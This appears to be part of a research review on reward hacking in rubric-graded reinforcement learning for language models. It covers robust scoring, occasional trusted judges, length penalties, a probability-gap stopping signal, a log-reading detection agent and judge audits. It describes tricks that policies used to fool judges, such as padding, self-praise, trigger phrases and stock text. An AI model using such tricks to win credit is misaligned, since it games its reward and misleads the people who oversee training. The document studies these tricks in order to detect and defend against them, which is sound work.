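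$$P(\text{criterion } j \text{ marked as met})=\Phi\big(a_j\,(z-b_j)\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. A network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the criterion's text. At each update, RRT then works as follows:

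1. The judge grades the responses, criterion by criterion.
2. For each response, RRT finds the quality that best explains its verdicts, assuming beforehand that quality follows a normal distribution around zero.
3. GRPO uses this quality as the reward, in place of the sum of points.
4. The network adjusts its predictions of difficulty and discrimination to fit the new verdicts.

Suppose three criteria carry equal points and have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1. Ordinary scoring gives 0.67 to any response that meets two of them. With a prior variance of 1, the estimated quality is 0.34 for a response that misses only the hardest criterion and 0.25 for one that misses only the easiest, because failing a criterion that most responses meet counts as evidence of lower quality.

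Random errors concentrated on one criterion make its verdicts less predictable from quality, which lowers the criterion's estimated discrimination and its influence. An error that affects many criteria in the same direction can't be detected this way, because it looks like a real difference in quality. Yazdani and colleagues saw this limit when they corrupted 20% of the relevant verdicts in various ways and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean verdicts. RRT came closer to the clean advantages than a simple count of met criteria did when the errors affected only some criteria, by 1.3 to 5.1 points out of 100. The simple count came closer by about a point when errors affected all criteria equally or when the judge was lenient toward long responses. They didn't train any policies on the corrupted verdicts.

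With GPT-5.5 as the judge and Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, ordinary GRPO raised the average share of available points on four sets of prompts from 70.0% to 73.8%, and RRT raised it to 75.5%. The improvement didn't carry over to other policies. On the share of criteria met, RRT was 0.2 points below ordinary GRPO with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points above it with Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had one training run. RRT's responses were shorter in every comparison, which may mean less padding. But the scores also came from model verdicts, so the results don't show whether RRT reduced false credit.

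RRT can save grading calls by choosing the most informative criteria and skipping the others, such as those that nearly every response meets. After grading each chosen criterion, it updates its estimate of the responses' quality and chooses again. With about half as many calls, the policy scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full grading, and each update took 24% to 29% less time. The network's added computation was about 0.1% of an update, after an initial fit that took 1 to 8 hours on a graphics processor.

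RRT assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality. This assumption mostly held in the data, where estimated quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. It would fail for a rubric that rewards both completeness and brevity, since longer answers tend to do better on completeness and worse on brevity. RRT also ignores the points the rubric assigns to each criterion, so a dangerous dosing error may count for no more than a missing detail.

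Shen and colleagues adjust for correlation by giving less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated, assuming they share noise, while RRT gives such criteria more influence, assuming they share a signal. If the judge's overall impression of a response affects all its verdicts, the shared part is error and RRT amplifies it. If good responses do tend to meet many criteria, reducing the weights discards useful information. The verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which is the case, so choosing between the methods requires some labels from a more trusted source.

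### A trusted judge on some updates

A more trusted judge may be too expensive to use throughout training but affordable to use occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested occasional use on their arithmetic problems by alternating between a faulty checker and a perfect one.

In the runs where the faulty checker had caused accuracy to level off, using the perfect checker on one update in ten largely recovered the lost accuracy, although the models learned more slowly than with a perfect checker throughout. In the run that had collapsed, using the perfect checker on one update in ten slowed the collapse only slightly. Preventing the collapse required using it on every other update.

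In most cases, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so both checkers accepted the answer. Once every response contained the trigger, the faulty checker gave them all the same reward and its updates had no effect. From then on, the models learned only from the perfect checker. This explains why accuracy recovered and why it took longer. It also means an unwanted habit, such as opening every answer with "Certainly", can remain after this training if the trusted checker doesn't penalize it.

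A rubric version would be expensive. *QUBRIC* needed 5,120 grading calls per update, so a panel of three trusted judges would need 15,360 for each update it graded. Averaged over the run, that is about 1,500 of these especially expensive calls per update if the panel graded one update in ten, and 7,700 if it graded one in two. There is also no perfect rubric judge. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, policies learned to mislead even the judge the researchers trusted most.

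Trusted verdicts might help more if the cases they cover are chosen carefully. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models that learned from their own majority votes. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers selected the problems, but not when they picked them at random. In rubric training, a trusted judge could grade the responses on which two cheaper judges disagree, which RaRE currently discards. This would still miss responses that both cheaper judges wrongly credit.

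### Penalties for known tricks

Developers can directly penalize a trait they already know a judge overrates, most commonly length. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a policy with and without a length penalty, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with answers limited to about 4,000 characters.

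| Training | HealthBench score | Average characters | Answers reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.296 | 3,869 | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini, length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LoRA | 0.295 | 1,629 | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97% |

The penalty cut the average length by more than half without lowering the score. The apparent gain of 0.018 is within the margin of error and may come partly from the length limit, which cuts off long answers before they are complete. This effect can be large. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored below the untrained model here, but well above it in the main test, which allowed answers eight times as long.

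A length penalty applies to useful text as well as padding. If 50 words of padding gain 0.01 in false credit on average, deducting 0.02 per 50 words removes the incentive to pad. The policy still gains by explaining the partial bicarbonate dose, which is worth 0.27. But it would lose by adding a correct 50-word detail worth 0.01, so the penalty also discourages minor points that the rubric's author wanted.

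Another approach is to add a criterion against the trick itself. He and colleagues (2025), whom Mahmoud and colleagues cite, saw policies add long evaluations of their own answers to impress the judge, and they proposed criteria against this. The weight such a criterion needs depends on how well the judge applies it. Suppose a trick earns false credit $b$ under the original rubric, and the new criterion has a share $w$ of the total weight and a Youden's J of $J_w$. The trick stops paying when

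$$w>\frac{b}{b+J_w}$$

For $b$ = 0.05, the criterion needs about 5% of the weight if its verdicts are perfect. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash recognized only 14% of overlong answers, so $J_w$ for a criterion against excess length could be at most 0.14, and the criterion would need at least 26% of the weight. A program that counts words would be a better choice. A judge can probably recognize self-praise such as "this answer is thorough and accurate" more easily, but the policy may find subtler wording.

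Developers can also retrain the judge to reject text that has fooled it. Some judges accept responses that consist of little more than a stock phrase or a single symbol. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for text that fooled a judge and retrained the judge to reject it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses happened again. But a new search found other text that the retrained judges still accepted in about 9% to 31% of cases, so a policy could still discover weaknesses that the retraining didn't cover.

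Rubrics can also be revised during training. One method compares pairs of responses from the current stage of training and adds criteria for the differences it finds. This helps most with specification errors, because new criteria can cover faults that appeared only after the policy changed. It helps with a judge's errors only if the new wording removes whatever misled the judge. Revising the rubric also changes what a given score means, so developers can't compare training rewards from before and after the revision. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest revising rubrics during training, using negative criteria and trying different weights as next steps, but they didn't test any of these.

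### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Penalties require someone to know the trick in advance. A stopping signal only has to show that the policy is no longer improving, so that developers can end the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt:

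1. For each of 300 test prompts, the policy writes ten responses with the rubric in view.
2. The policy computes the average log-probability per token of each response, once with the rubric in the prompt ($\ell^{\text{rubric}}$) and once without it ($\ell^{\text{plain}}$).
3. The gap is the average difference over all $N$ responses:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell^{\text{plain}}_i-\ell^{\text{rubric}}_i\right)$$

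The gap is normally negative, because the responses are more likely when the rubric is in the prompt. If the average log-probability is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to include the required content without the rubric in the prompt, the gap moves toward zero. A policy that only learns to write text the judge wrongly grades as containing that content shouldn't close the gap in the same way, which may be why the signal works.

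In the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the gap rose and fell with the reference reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap and the reference reward both peaked in the middle of training, although the training reward kept rising. The two peaks were always within 100 updates of each other. In the medical run, the reference reward fell by only about 0.02 after its peak, so stopping 100 updates late would have done little harm. Mahmoud and colleagues also checked that longer responses didn't explain the pattern. However, they trained only once in each setting, and a peak is recognizable only after the gap has started to fall.

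The gap can't reveal a specification error, because it uses the responses that the rubric elicits as the target. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but judges not shown the rubric rated the policy's answers as worse than the untrained model's.

### An agent that reads training logs

The self-internalization gap doesn't show what the policy has started doing wrong, so Wang and colleagues built an agent to identify it. The agent is a language model that searches the training logs for signs of exploitation. It is given the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from each step, but not the added bonus or how the score was calculated. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a feature that may have become more common, and measures how common that feature is at different steps. It then narrows down when the increase began and examines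 high-scoring responses as a check. If no proposed feature holds up under these checks, it ends without raising an alarm.

The researchers tested the agent on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had exploited a known bonus.

| Feature with a bonus | Known onset, step | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone, HealthBench | 68 | 75 |
| Particular words, HealthBench | 91 | 86 |
| Particular words, VerInstruct | 116 | 132 |
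| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 482 |

The agent's estimates were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the three-part format, whose onset is uncertain by more than 100 steps. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, also detected all six cases but dated them less accurately, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps depending on which model it used. Simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six. Gradual changes in style are easier to detect by comparing responses from different stages of training.

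These six runs were a fairly easy test. Each had one strong bias, and the policy exploited it every time, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also works best when it has late responses to compare with early ones, and by then the policy has already changed. It may be most useful for choosing a checkpoint to return to and identifying the feature to penalize in the next run, though it doesn't propose or make repairs itself.

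### Auditing the judge on current responses

Neither the gap nor the agent measures the judge's accuracy. Measuring it requires trusted verdicts on the policy's current responses, because error rates from before training may no longer apply. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the false positive and false negative rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a study in which a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The study compared different models rather than stages of one training run, so a judge's error rates might change less as a single policy improves.

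An audit needs enough unmet criteria to detect a change in the false positive rate. If experts label 200 unmet criteria at each of two checkpoints, a rise from 15% to 25% would be about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. When responses meet 30% of their criteria, finding 200 unmet criteria takes about 290 verdicts per checkpoint. Detecting a rise from 15% to 20% with the same confidence would take roughly four times as many labels. These numbers assume errors are independent. If one misleading response causes several wrong verdicts, the audit has to cover more responses.

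A random sample gives unbiased error rates but may contain few of the responses that influence training most. Developers could therefore label a second sample from the highest-scoring responses and look for features shared by the wrong verdicts. They could also use Mahmoud and colleagues' measure of newly credited criteria to focus the labeling on what the judge has just begun to reward. A panel of models is cheaper than experts, but people still have to label some of the responses, because a panel can't reveal mistakes that all of its members share with the training judge.
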